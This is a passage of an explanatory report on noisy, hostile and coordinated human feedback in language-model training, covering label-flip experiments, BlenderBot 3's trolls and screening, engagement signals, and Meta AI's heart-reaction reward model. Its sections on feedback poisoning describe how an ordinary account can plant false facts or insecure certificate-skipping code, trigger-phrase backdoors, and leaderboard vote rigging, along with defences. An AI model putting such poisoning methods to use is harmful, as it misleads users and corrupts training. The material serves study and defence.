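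A smaller lead takes more votes to distinguish from chance. The random scatter in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead half as large needs about four times as many votes for the same certainty. The number of votes needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Judgements flipped at random | Signal that remains | Data needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|
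| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |

A company that knows e can estimate the true lead by dividing the measured lead by 1 − 2e. The division also magnifies random variation, so the company still needs the extra votes.

Errors that lean one way can do more harm than random ones. Suppose 60% of users think A is better, but a quarter of them vote for B because it is friendlier. If everyone else votes as they think, A gets 45% and loses, even though only 15% of the votes are wrong. If 25% of the votes had been wrong at random, A would still have won with 55%. Collecting more votes with the same bias would only make the company more certain that B is better.

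### Experiments with flipped labels

Wrong labels are common even in data from paid annotators. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) says that 20% to 40% of pairs of answers are usually labelled wrongly, counting a label as wrong if it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's judgement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human judgements that Anthropic collected. The paper also argues that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of these "errors" must be differences of taste, since two answers can be so close in quality that neither label is really wrong.

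Gao, Alon and Metzler treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth, as the experiments on over-optimisation had done. They tested small language models of 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a conversation. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the small models on them with DPO. They counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

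Until about 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly fits the arithmetic, because the amount of data needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply, while the experiment used a fixed amount. Training still improved the models when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made them slightly worse at 50%.

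The team tried three types of error: purely random flips, flips that were more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and errors from adding random noise to the gold model's scores. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate. Filtering, which dropped pairs of answers with similar gold-model scores, did nothing against purely random flips, since these were just as common among the remaining pairs. It helped against the other two types, even though it discarded more than half of the data. However, the filter relied on the gold model's scores, which no company has, so the gains are probably larger than a real filter would achieve. A stronger drift penalty generally didn't help, and sometimes made matters worse.

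Other experiments with random labels found similarly mild effects. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark after normal training and 0.757 when half of its training labels were random. A random choice between two answers is right about half the time, so randomizing half the labels is comparable to flipping 25% of them. When every label was random, the score was 0.532, close to chance.

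A benchmark score may not show all of the loss, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the result. He tracked the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which determines how strongly a language model learns to favour one answer over another. This gap halved with 16% of the labels wrong in the model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% wrong in the one with 2 billion. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped.

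Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Its scores also depended more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. So even random errors can bias a reward model, because it learns superficial features when the labels provide nothing better to learn. One weakness of the experiment is that the "clean" labels were the original HH-RLHF labels, which may already contain many errors.

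It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers differed least nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% whose answers differed most left it mostly intact. This seems to conflict with Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than random ones. The results probably differ because their procedure still labelled close pairs correctly at least half the time on average. Wu reversed every one of them, so the reward model had no correct labels on such pairs to offset the wrong ones.

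When two answers are close, people's preferences between them can be very weak. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, he showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. Participants failed to object in 91% of these trials, and some defended the answer they had just rejected. Their choices also matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. People who tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while scrolling probably have even weaker preferences.

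### When the errors lean one way

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) directly compares random and one-sided errors. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, with labels flipped either at random or according to the length of the answers, and measured how often the trained model still ranked the better answer first (guessing would give 50%). It tested plain DPO and two methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, Dr.DPO and its own GAPO.

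| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

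Flipping 10% of labels by length hurt plain DPO more than flipping 40% at random. The two tolerant methods held up against a few length-based errors but lost most of their advantage as the errors increased. At 40%, Dr.DPO fell below chance, ranking the worse answer first more than half the time. Some of DPO's figures rise slightly with more errors, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between random and length-based flips is far larger.

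Another approach is to estimate how likely each pair's label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes such a method and reports that it outperformed several other noise-tolerant methods, while plain DPO was among the most sensitive to flipped labels. The researchers tested the method on flips they had generated themselves. With real ratings, a company has to discover which features correlate with errors.

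### One annotator or three

Companies can reduce random error by asking several people to judge the same pair of answers, but this costs more. While developing its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta tested whether the extra labels were worth having. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators choose the more engaging answer in each pair, using answers from real conversations. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every pair with one label picked at random, and every pair with all three labels, even when they conflicted.

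All three versions worked about equally well. On test pairs with unanimous labels, a reward model that scored each answer separately was right 70.9% of the time after training on unanimous labels and 71.0% after training on one random label per pair, up from 66.8% before this training. A second reward model, which compared the two answers directly, was right 72.9% and 72.5% of the time, respectively, after the same training.

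This is consistent with a simple calculation. Suppose every annotator makes independent errors on 25% of pairs, and a company can pay for 300 judgements. If it collects one judgement on each of 300 pairs, they provide as much information as 75 perfect judgements. If it collects three judgements on each of 100 pairs and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, about 44 pairs remain, with less than 4% of them labelled wrongly. These provide as much information as about 38 perfect judgements, half as much as the first approach.

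Agreement was far more important for testing a reward model. When Nie and colleagues tested the models on pairs with a single random label, errors in those labels hid a real improvement from training. The measured accuracy of the model that scored answers separately rose only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%.

The researchers warn that factual tasks may still need stricter agreement, because they tested only judgements of how engaging an answer was. Even strict agreement cannot remove an error that all three annotators share, such as belief in the same myth.

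### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta had tried learning from the public several years earlier. In August 2022, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a bot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store what users told it. The team argued that paid annotators would never provide enough data and might not share real users' interests. They planned to train new versions in large batches on the conversations and ratings of people who had agreed to share them, and to publish the data.

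Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". Between August and mid-November, 31% of users rated at least one message. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2.3% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and about 2.2% a thumbs-down. The bot was a research prototype with a banner saying that feedback could improve it, which may help explain why people rated it so often.

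About 30% of the volunteers were hostile by Xu and colleagues' measure, which classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. They admit that this cut-off is fairly arbitrary. The share of hostile users depended on how people had found the site. A small group that came through advertisements before the launch behaved much better than the crowd that came after the news coverage, many of whom wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

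### Telling trolls from helpers

The BlenderBot team had expected trolls and had already built an artificial test of how to deal with them, described in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The test trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled. Half of these users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls, and each labelled about ten messages. The standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so 40% of all labels were wrong.

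The basic method for finding suspicious labels was cross-validation. The team split the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one of them, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. After repeating this for every part, they could remove every label that differed from the model's prediction. In the better method, the team first removed everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and then removed any suspicious labels from the remaining users.

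A user's record is useful because trolls usually misbehave more than once. Suppose the model is right about 80% of messages. When it disagrees with a single label, the model could easily be the one that is wrong. But over ten messages it will disagree with an honest user about twice and with a standard troll about seven times, so the two are much easier to tell apart.

| Trolls' behaviour | Classifier errors without screening | With screening of users and labels | If all wrong labels could be removed |
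|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Usually give the wrong label | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Usually label at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Send only disguised abuse and mark it safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Screening eliminated most of the damage from clumsy trolls but failed against the "gaslight" trolls in the last row, who sent only subtly abusive messages and marked them all as safe. None of the methods did better than ordinary training against them, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A screening model trained on the trolls' labels has no basis for rejecting them. Coordinated false ratings on one subject are hard to screen out for the same reason.

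When there were no trolls, screening raised the error rate slightly because it threw out some honest raters' labels. The harm could be greater for factual questions. When most users like a confident wrong answer, the few who check it and give it a thumbs-down will disagree with a model trained on everyone's ratings. If they do this often enough, a screening method based on disagreement will class them as trolls and delete the most valuable ratings in the data.

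Ju and colleagues also tried user-level screening on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it again worked better than judging each message alone. Paid annotators had judged 31% of the human messages they saw to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. But this test looked for bad messages rather than false ratings, and people who are rude to a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly.

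### How good were the volunteers' thumbs?

Xu and colleagues asked paid annotators to judge the same bot messages that users had rated, and found that many hostile users rated honestly. In hostile conversations, annotators approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. The ratings don't explain all of that gap, because annotators approved of fewer of the bot's messages overall in hostile conversations. Hostile users also gave fewer ratings per message, which limited the damage they could do.

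Thumbs-down ratings were the larger problem. Annotators approved of 90% of liked messages but also of 83% of unrated ones, so a thumbs-up was not very informative. A thumbs-down was more informative, but users often gave it to messages that annotators approved of, including 38% of those marked off topic and 53% of those marked nonsensical. Weighted by how common each rating was, these figures imply that annotators disagreed with about 30% of all thumbs, mostly because users had rejected replies that annotators considered good. Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' errors, since the users knew what they had wanted from the conversation.

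Xu and colleagues used the thumbs ratings to train a reward model that classified replies as good or bad. They also tested the effect of adding user-level screening.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs after screening | 82.0% |
| Paid annotators' labels | 88.8% |
| Annotators' labels and screened thumbs | 89.2% |

Screening the users added 1.3 percentage points, while switching to paid annotators added 8.1, even though the annotators gave only about 23,000 labels and the users gave more than 94,000 thumbs. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because annotators also supplied the correct answers in the test. Still, their labels were far more useful than the larger number of thumbs from users, and adding the screened thumbs to them made little difference.

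### From BlenderBot 3 to BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues then trained the chatbot itself, first comparing methods on a version with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to imitate good replies and to make the words of bad replies less probable. Using the users' thumbs directly brought little or no benefit. The share of replies that the main reward model accepted rose from 83.3% to 85.1%, but the replies had less in common with ones that experts had written. Training a reward model on the thumbs and using it to label every reply in the data, including the unrated ones, worked better and raised the acceptance rate to 89.5%. The reward model averaged over thousands of ratings, so a single careless thumb had less influence. Labeling the replies with the main reward model, which had also learned from annotators and safety data, gave 90.4%, though the same model then supplied both the training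 labels and the score.

The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of training with the main reward model and a safety classifier. The team discarded good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. After the first round, they noticed that the reward model was missing some obvious faults, such as repeated phrases, and added simple rules to catch them. Annotators approved of 85.3% of the original bot's replies, and of 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% of the successor's after the first, second and third rounds. In 957 new conversations with the public, the share of messages with a thumbs-up rose from 2.1% to 3.5%, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.6% to 1.4%.

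With BlenderBot 3x, public feedback therefore made a chatbot better by the standards of both annotators and users. It is weaker evidence about the value of the thumbs themselves, because paid annotators had supplied much of the reward model's accuracy. The team also reported no full-size version trained without screening, so how much screening contributed to the final bot is unknown. Annotators looked for faults such as replies that were off topic, nonsensical, repetitive or inappropriate, but the evaluation did not separately test whether replies were true.

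After training on the reward model's labels, the small model's share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team then added examples of when to change the subject and when not to, which raised the share above 99%.

### Longer conversations or happier users

Most BlenderBot users never clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but nearly all of them left other evidence of how they felt. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of the bot's messages and checked whether the user replied to each one, whether the reply was long, and whether it sounded positive or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a bot message would produce that reaction.

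They used best-of-n sampling rather than retraining the bot. The classifier chose among 20 replies from a version with 3 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour. Its results matched the researchers' own judgments more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction the classifier predicted | Annotators' preference over the original bot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
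|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User responds positively, in at least 5 words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User responds with joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The second column is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. Choosing replies that would keep people writing made the bot more confrontational, perhaps because people often respond to provocation. Choosing replies that would make people happy had the opposite effect and halved the share of controversial replies. The differences in unfriendliness are only a few points, so they are less certain than the change in controversial replies.

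Annotators most liked the replies that came from predicting long responses, but these replies were also unfriendly more often than the original bot's. So annotators can prefer a set of replies overall even when more of them have a fault that is easy to spot if someone looks for it. Most of the signals also made the bot ask for information more often, sometimes unrelated to the conversation, because a question is an easy way to get a reply.

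Optimizing a chatbot for joy is also risky in some conversations. Pang and colleagues point out that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's bad day or anger at an injustice.

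## Coordinated false ratings that plant errors

Unlike the hostile users of BlenderBot 3, who had no common plan, an attacker with a plan can give false ratings only to answers about one claim, so that the next version of the model repeats that claim to everyone else. Security researchers call this *feedback poisoning*.

### What an ordinary account can do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with only a user account could plant an error in a model. Their attacker can write any prompt and rate any answer, but cannot edit the answers, see the training data or choose the training method. A rating can only strengthen or weaken something the model has already written, and no model will on its own describe an animal the attacker has just made up. These limits seem to leave the attacker little room.

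The attacker therefore needs prompts that lead the model to write the false statement some of the time, and gives the false answers a thumbs-up and the harmless ones a thumbs-down. If the model never writes the false statement, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, training has little left to change. The team's prompts produced the false statement in 47% of answers from Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B-beta, both open models with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5 wrote it 43% of the time, so using a stronger model does not prevent this step, though the team did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

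In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples with KTO, the method that learns from single good or bad marks. The attacker supplied 200 of them. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for honest feedback, because no real users took part. The researchers also checked the results on Qwen.

The attacker tried to plant descriptions of invented animals, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, and insecure Python code. The code didn't check websites' security certificates, so an eavesdropper could intercept the data. After training, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice and open-ended questions about these subjects, without using the attacker's prompts.

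| Planted content | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional facts | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Mostly absent |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% comes from a version of the attack in which the rated conversations were closer to the later test questions. The 34% starting rate for financial news means Zephyr often accepted plausible false headlines before the attack.

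### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering it

The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, where the model has to produce the false statement itself instead of picking it from multiple-choice options. With 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned, the model answered open questions about the invented animals and the financial news much as it had before. Planted facts appeared in 16% of open-ended answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

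Getting the model to write insecure code took only the original 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than overwriting what it knows. Code that skips the certificate check runs normally, so a user who tests it may find nothing wrong and may even give it an honest thumbs-up.

KTO can teach a model a false fact. When the researchers gave themselves access to the training data and paired plain questions with false answers, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 93% of open-ended answers. An attacker without that access is less effective because the model learns the falsehood in the context of an odd prompt, and only part of what it learns carries over to ordinary questions.

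The attack was much weaker under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The paper reports 5% for open-ended answers and 11% for the multiple-choice test, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the rise over the untrained model. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect as comparable to the one under KTO, but on either reading 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO result supports the claim that the problem is not unique to KTO, but not that all preference optimisation is equally vulnerable.

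The attacks barely changed the models' scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test. Zephyr scored 63.2% before training and about 60% after the attack with fictional facts. The attack with false financial news raised the score by two points. A company that relied on such a benchmark would not notice the attack, because the benchmark has no questions about the subjects the attacker chose.

### Why the number of false ratings matters more than their share

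The most worrying result is that diluting the poisoned examples weakened the attack only slightly. With 200 poisoned examples among 1,800 clean ones (10% of the total), the model chose the false financial news 81% of the time. With 100 among 10,000 (about 1%), it still did so 73% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues think this happens because every poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction, while clean examples about recipes or essays push it in directions unrelated to the S&P 500. Only clean examples about the same claim can cancel the attack. Suppose a company collects a million honest ratings, of which 50 are on answers about a small drug firm, and an attacker adds 200 false ones about that firm. The false ratings are 0.02% of the total but 80% of those about the firm. By this reasoning, obscure subjects are the most exposed, and a claim that thousands of honest users rate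 would be much harder to shift, though the team didn't test a widely rated claim.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

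The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These figures can't be converted directly into a number of false ratings. The attackers in these experiments wrote the poisoned text themselves, and clean data is unlikely to teach a model anything about a rare trigger phrase, so little in the training data would have counteracted the planted behaviour. A false claim about a well-known company, by contrast, has to compete with all the other training text about that company. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened one of the planted behaviours, and the team did not test whether those planted during pretraining would survive full post-training.

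A theoretical result seems to conflict with this. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference data to a fixed training set may need a large amount of it to mislead RLHF. The amount probably depends on the goal, since changing one answer on an obscure subject should take much less data than changing a model's general behavior.

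### Attackers who also write the answers

An earlier paper, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), studied a more powerful attacker, who writes both the answers to prompts and the labels. Someone could do this by slipping examples into a public dataset that companies download. The attacker wanted the model to mention one of six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, in either a good or a bad light. With two public datasets, this made 24 cases. The attacker added 3,500 pairs to one dataset (about 1% of the data) and 2,000 to the other (about 5%).

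The researchers used the poisoned data twice, first to train an 11-billion-parameter language model to imitate the preferred answers and then to train a reward model. In each of three further rounds, the language model generated 32 answers per prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the language model was trained on those answers. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the intended answers became more frequent and reached at least 10%. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of the final model's answers contained it. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it stayed at 3% of answers or less.

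The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean pairs as unpoisoned ones, at about 72%, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the attack. A few conversations with the finished chatbot would have exposed the most extreme cases, in which the chatbot brought up the name even where it was irrelevant. A subtler attacker would want the praise to appear only in answers to certain questions, but the team left that kind of attack for later work.

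### From test models to commercial chatbots

Hillel and colleagues do not describe an attack on a commercial chatbot. They contacted the major providers about the weakness and note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. Their experiments trained the model directly on every conversation the attacker rated, but a company may discard most ratings or use them differently.

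Planting an error could be much harder if the company uses thumbs ratings to train a separate reward model. The language model then learns from new answers that it writes to other prompts, and the reward model can only strengthen a false claim that appears in those answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a language model that already mentioned the target name in more than about 5% of its answers.

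A model will almost never mention an invented animal by chance, so a reward model would probably block that attack. But models do sometimes write insecure code unprompted. Subtle faults that the model already produces therefore look like the more serious threat to a company that trains a reward model on thumbs ratings. Neither team directly tested an attack that used such faults against a reward model.

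### Limits on accounts

Much of the evidence on stopping false votes comes from leaderboards, where an attacker wants to change a model's rank and not its training. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until users have voted. Roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking, after the attacker had trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote an answer. The paper gives the cost of an attack with N actions as

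cost = (N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

where m is the number of actions that the site allows per account, and N/m is rounded up. Without any defences, the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Requiring a login raises the cost per account, limits on use lower m, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) raises the cost per action.

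The same formula suggests that limits alone would do little against planted facts, because the attacker needs so few ratings. With a limit of ten ratings per account, 200 false ratings take only 20 accounts. A company that has more ratings than it needs can make the attack harder by training on a random sample. If it uses one rating in 20, the attacker needs about 4,000 ratings from 400 accounts to get 200 into the training data. The leaderboard researchers concede that no limit will stop an attacker who can pay many real people to vote. Chatbot Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings as of January 2025.

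### Odd prompts and odd voters

Rejecting prompts that someone has already used would add about $2.20 to the cost of each false vote on the leaderboard, mostly because the attacker would have to train the classifier to recognise models from their answers to a new prompt. An attacker who gives false thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot doesn't need a classifier, and so could get around this defence much more cheaply.

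Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested filters on simulated votes. Suspending accounts that cast the same vote too many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack. A statistical test for unusual voters also caught some cleverer attacks. But when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the test's detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker gave up less than 15% of the gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records was also only partly effective. In one simulation, the best attack moved a model up ten places without much filtering and six with the strictest filter.

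Filtering might work better against planted facts, because an attacker with only a user account can't write the answers and has to put the false statement into the prompts, so the answer largely repeats the user's own message. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered their poisoned answers hard to detect because their attacker could make them closely resemble normal ones. A company could ignore ratings on answers that largely repeat the prompt, but it would also lose honest ratings from people who wanted a text proofread or shortened. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so how much this would help is unknown.

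### Comparing users with one another

Comparing ratings works well when many people judge the same answer, but usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) addresses this problem in an earlier kind of system, a classifier that learns from its users' corrections. Majority voting is impossible with one piece of feedback per item, so the method tracks how reliable each user has been over time. The BlenderBot team screened users based on the same idea, and it worked only against clumsy trolls.

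A patient attacker can also build a good record before submitting false ratings. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyses this problem for AI agents that report one another's misconduct to a system that can verify the reports. If true and false reports count equally towards an agent's reputation, it can file two false reports for every true one and keep a positive reputation indefinitely. If each false report counts three times as much as a true one, an agent whose reports are half false still settles at a reputation of 0.25, however many it files. Its reputation keeps falling only if each further false report counts more than the last.

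All of this requires a way to find out which reports were false. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) similarly gives more weight to raters whose earlier judgements came closer to the actual outcome. A company can get such outcomes for code it can run, but it has none for most thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. An attacker could then rate honestly on everything except the one subject they are targeting and look like an excellent rater.

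Some misleading ratings come from people who aren't trying to plant an error. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences if this pulls the final model closer to their own views. It proposes a training method that is more robust to such misreporting and doesn't depend on paying people to be truthful. Ratings that exaggerate an honest opinion are even harder to detect than trolling, because other users may sincerely hold that opinion.

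### Trusted data and fact tests

Because bad ratings are so hard to identify, a company may do better to limit their effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from their poisoned language models. It picked few of the answers the attacker wanted until these made up most of the language model's output. The researchers recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least on different data from the language model. A company could do this by paying annotators to label the reward model's training data. Applying KTO or DPO directly to users' ratings removes this protection, because there is no second model to reject a planted claim.

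Developers can also make the training method less sensitive to false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberately reversed labels, and notes that earlier work on training from a fixed dataset had mostly dealt with random errors. Malicious users can do more than reverse labels, because they also choose what the conversations are about.

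A test before release is the last chance to catch a planted error, but it is hard to know what to ask. If an attack has changed the answer to one of 100,000 questions that users might ask, a test of 1,000 of those questions drawn at random has a 1% chance of including it. The company can choose questions better by using its own feedback data, since an attacker who wants to plant a claim must leave ratings on that subject. It could pick out subjects with an unusual burst of ratings, ask the old and new versions of the model about them, and check any answers that differ against a reliable source. This remains a suggestion, because the experiments on planted facts tested only questions that the researchers already knew to ask.

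The form of the questions also matters. Testers using open questions would have missed nearly all of the fictional facts that Hillel and colleagues planted, but they would have found them with multiple-choice questions. They could have found the insecure code just by asking the model for a program and reading it.

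## Heart reactions as a training target at Meta AI

Honest ratings can also push a model in a direction its developers did not intend. This happened at Meta when Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more heart reactions and then compared them in live use. A user gives a heart by pressing and holding a reply and choosing the emoji.

### Why hearts and not thumbs

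The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. They used a logistic regression to relate the frequency of each reaction to users' odds of staying (the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving), controlling for several other factors, including how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images.

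| Reaction given 10 percentage points more often | Odds of staying multiplied by | Share who stay, if it would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

The 30% starting point is invented. The team chose hearts because they had a stronger positive link with users staying than thumbs-up did, and because they tended to follow encouraging messages. Thumbs-down had a negative link with staying that was almost as strong as the positive link for hearts, but the team did not use it in training.

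These figures are correlations. People who use Meta AI for company may give hearts freely and return the following week regardless of how good the answers are. Controlling for the number of prompts does not separate them from people who send just as many prompts to check spelling. A difference of ten percentage points, or one extra heart in every ten messages, is also very large for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages, so the regression mostly compares people who react a lot with people who never do.

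### Predicting a heart

The reward model started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Given up to ten turns of a conversation, the user's latest message and the reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would get a heart.

After training the heart model on a million examples, the team tested it on 5,000 later conversations and measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen message with a heart higher than a randomly chosen message without one. The model got 0.85, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The raised share of hearts in the training data, 10% instead of 0.1%, does not distort this figure, because AUROC always compares one message of each kind.

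But the two messages usually come from different conversations. A model that only recognised grateful users would do well on this test, even if it couldn't tell which of two replies to the same user was better. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether ratings of individual replies can teach a model to compare replies. They kept one reply at random from each pair in a public Anthropic dataset, with its label of "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than one trained on full pairs, and the gap almost vanished with more than 100,000 examples.

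This is easier than learning from hearts. Each prompt in the dataset came with one accepted and one rejected answer, and chance decided which label remained, so no kind of prompt had more good marks than another. In Meta AI's traffic, however, affectionate conversations get far more hearts than requests for facts do.

A third test is more convincing because it used the same prompts for every version of the chatbot. The team took ten versions, none trained directly on hearts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts. They then compared these averages with how much the rate of heart reactions changed when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line. Ten versions is a small sample, but the standard formula still gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99.

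Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that the score alone would mainly measure positive tone. They also caution that other signals, especially long-term ones such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a reply.

### Three versions of one model

For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. It used a variant of a method that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues proposed in *The Perfect Blend* (2024) to deal with reward hacking and conflicting goals. The team trained each version on the best of four answers to each prompt, as picked by the reward model for that type of prompt, and penalized drift. Meta then A/B tested the three versions, with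 at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages that got a heart | 0.10% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
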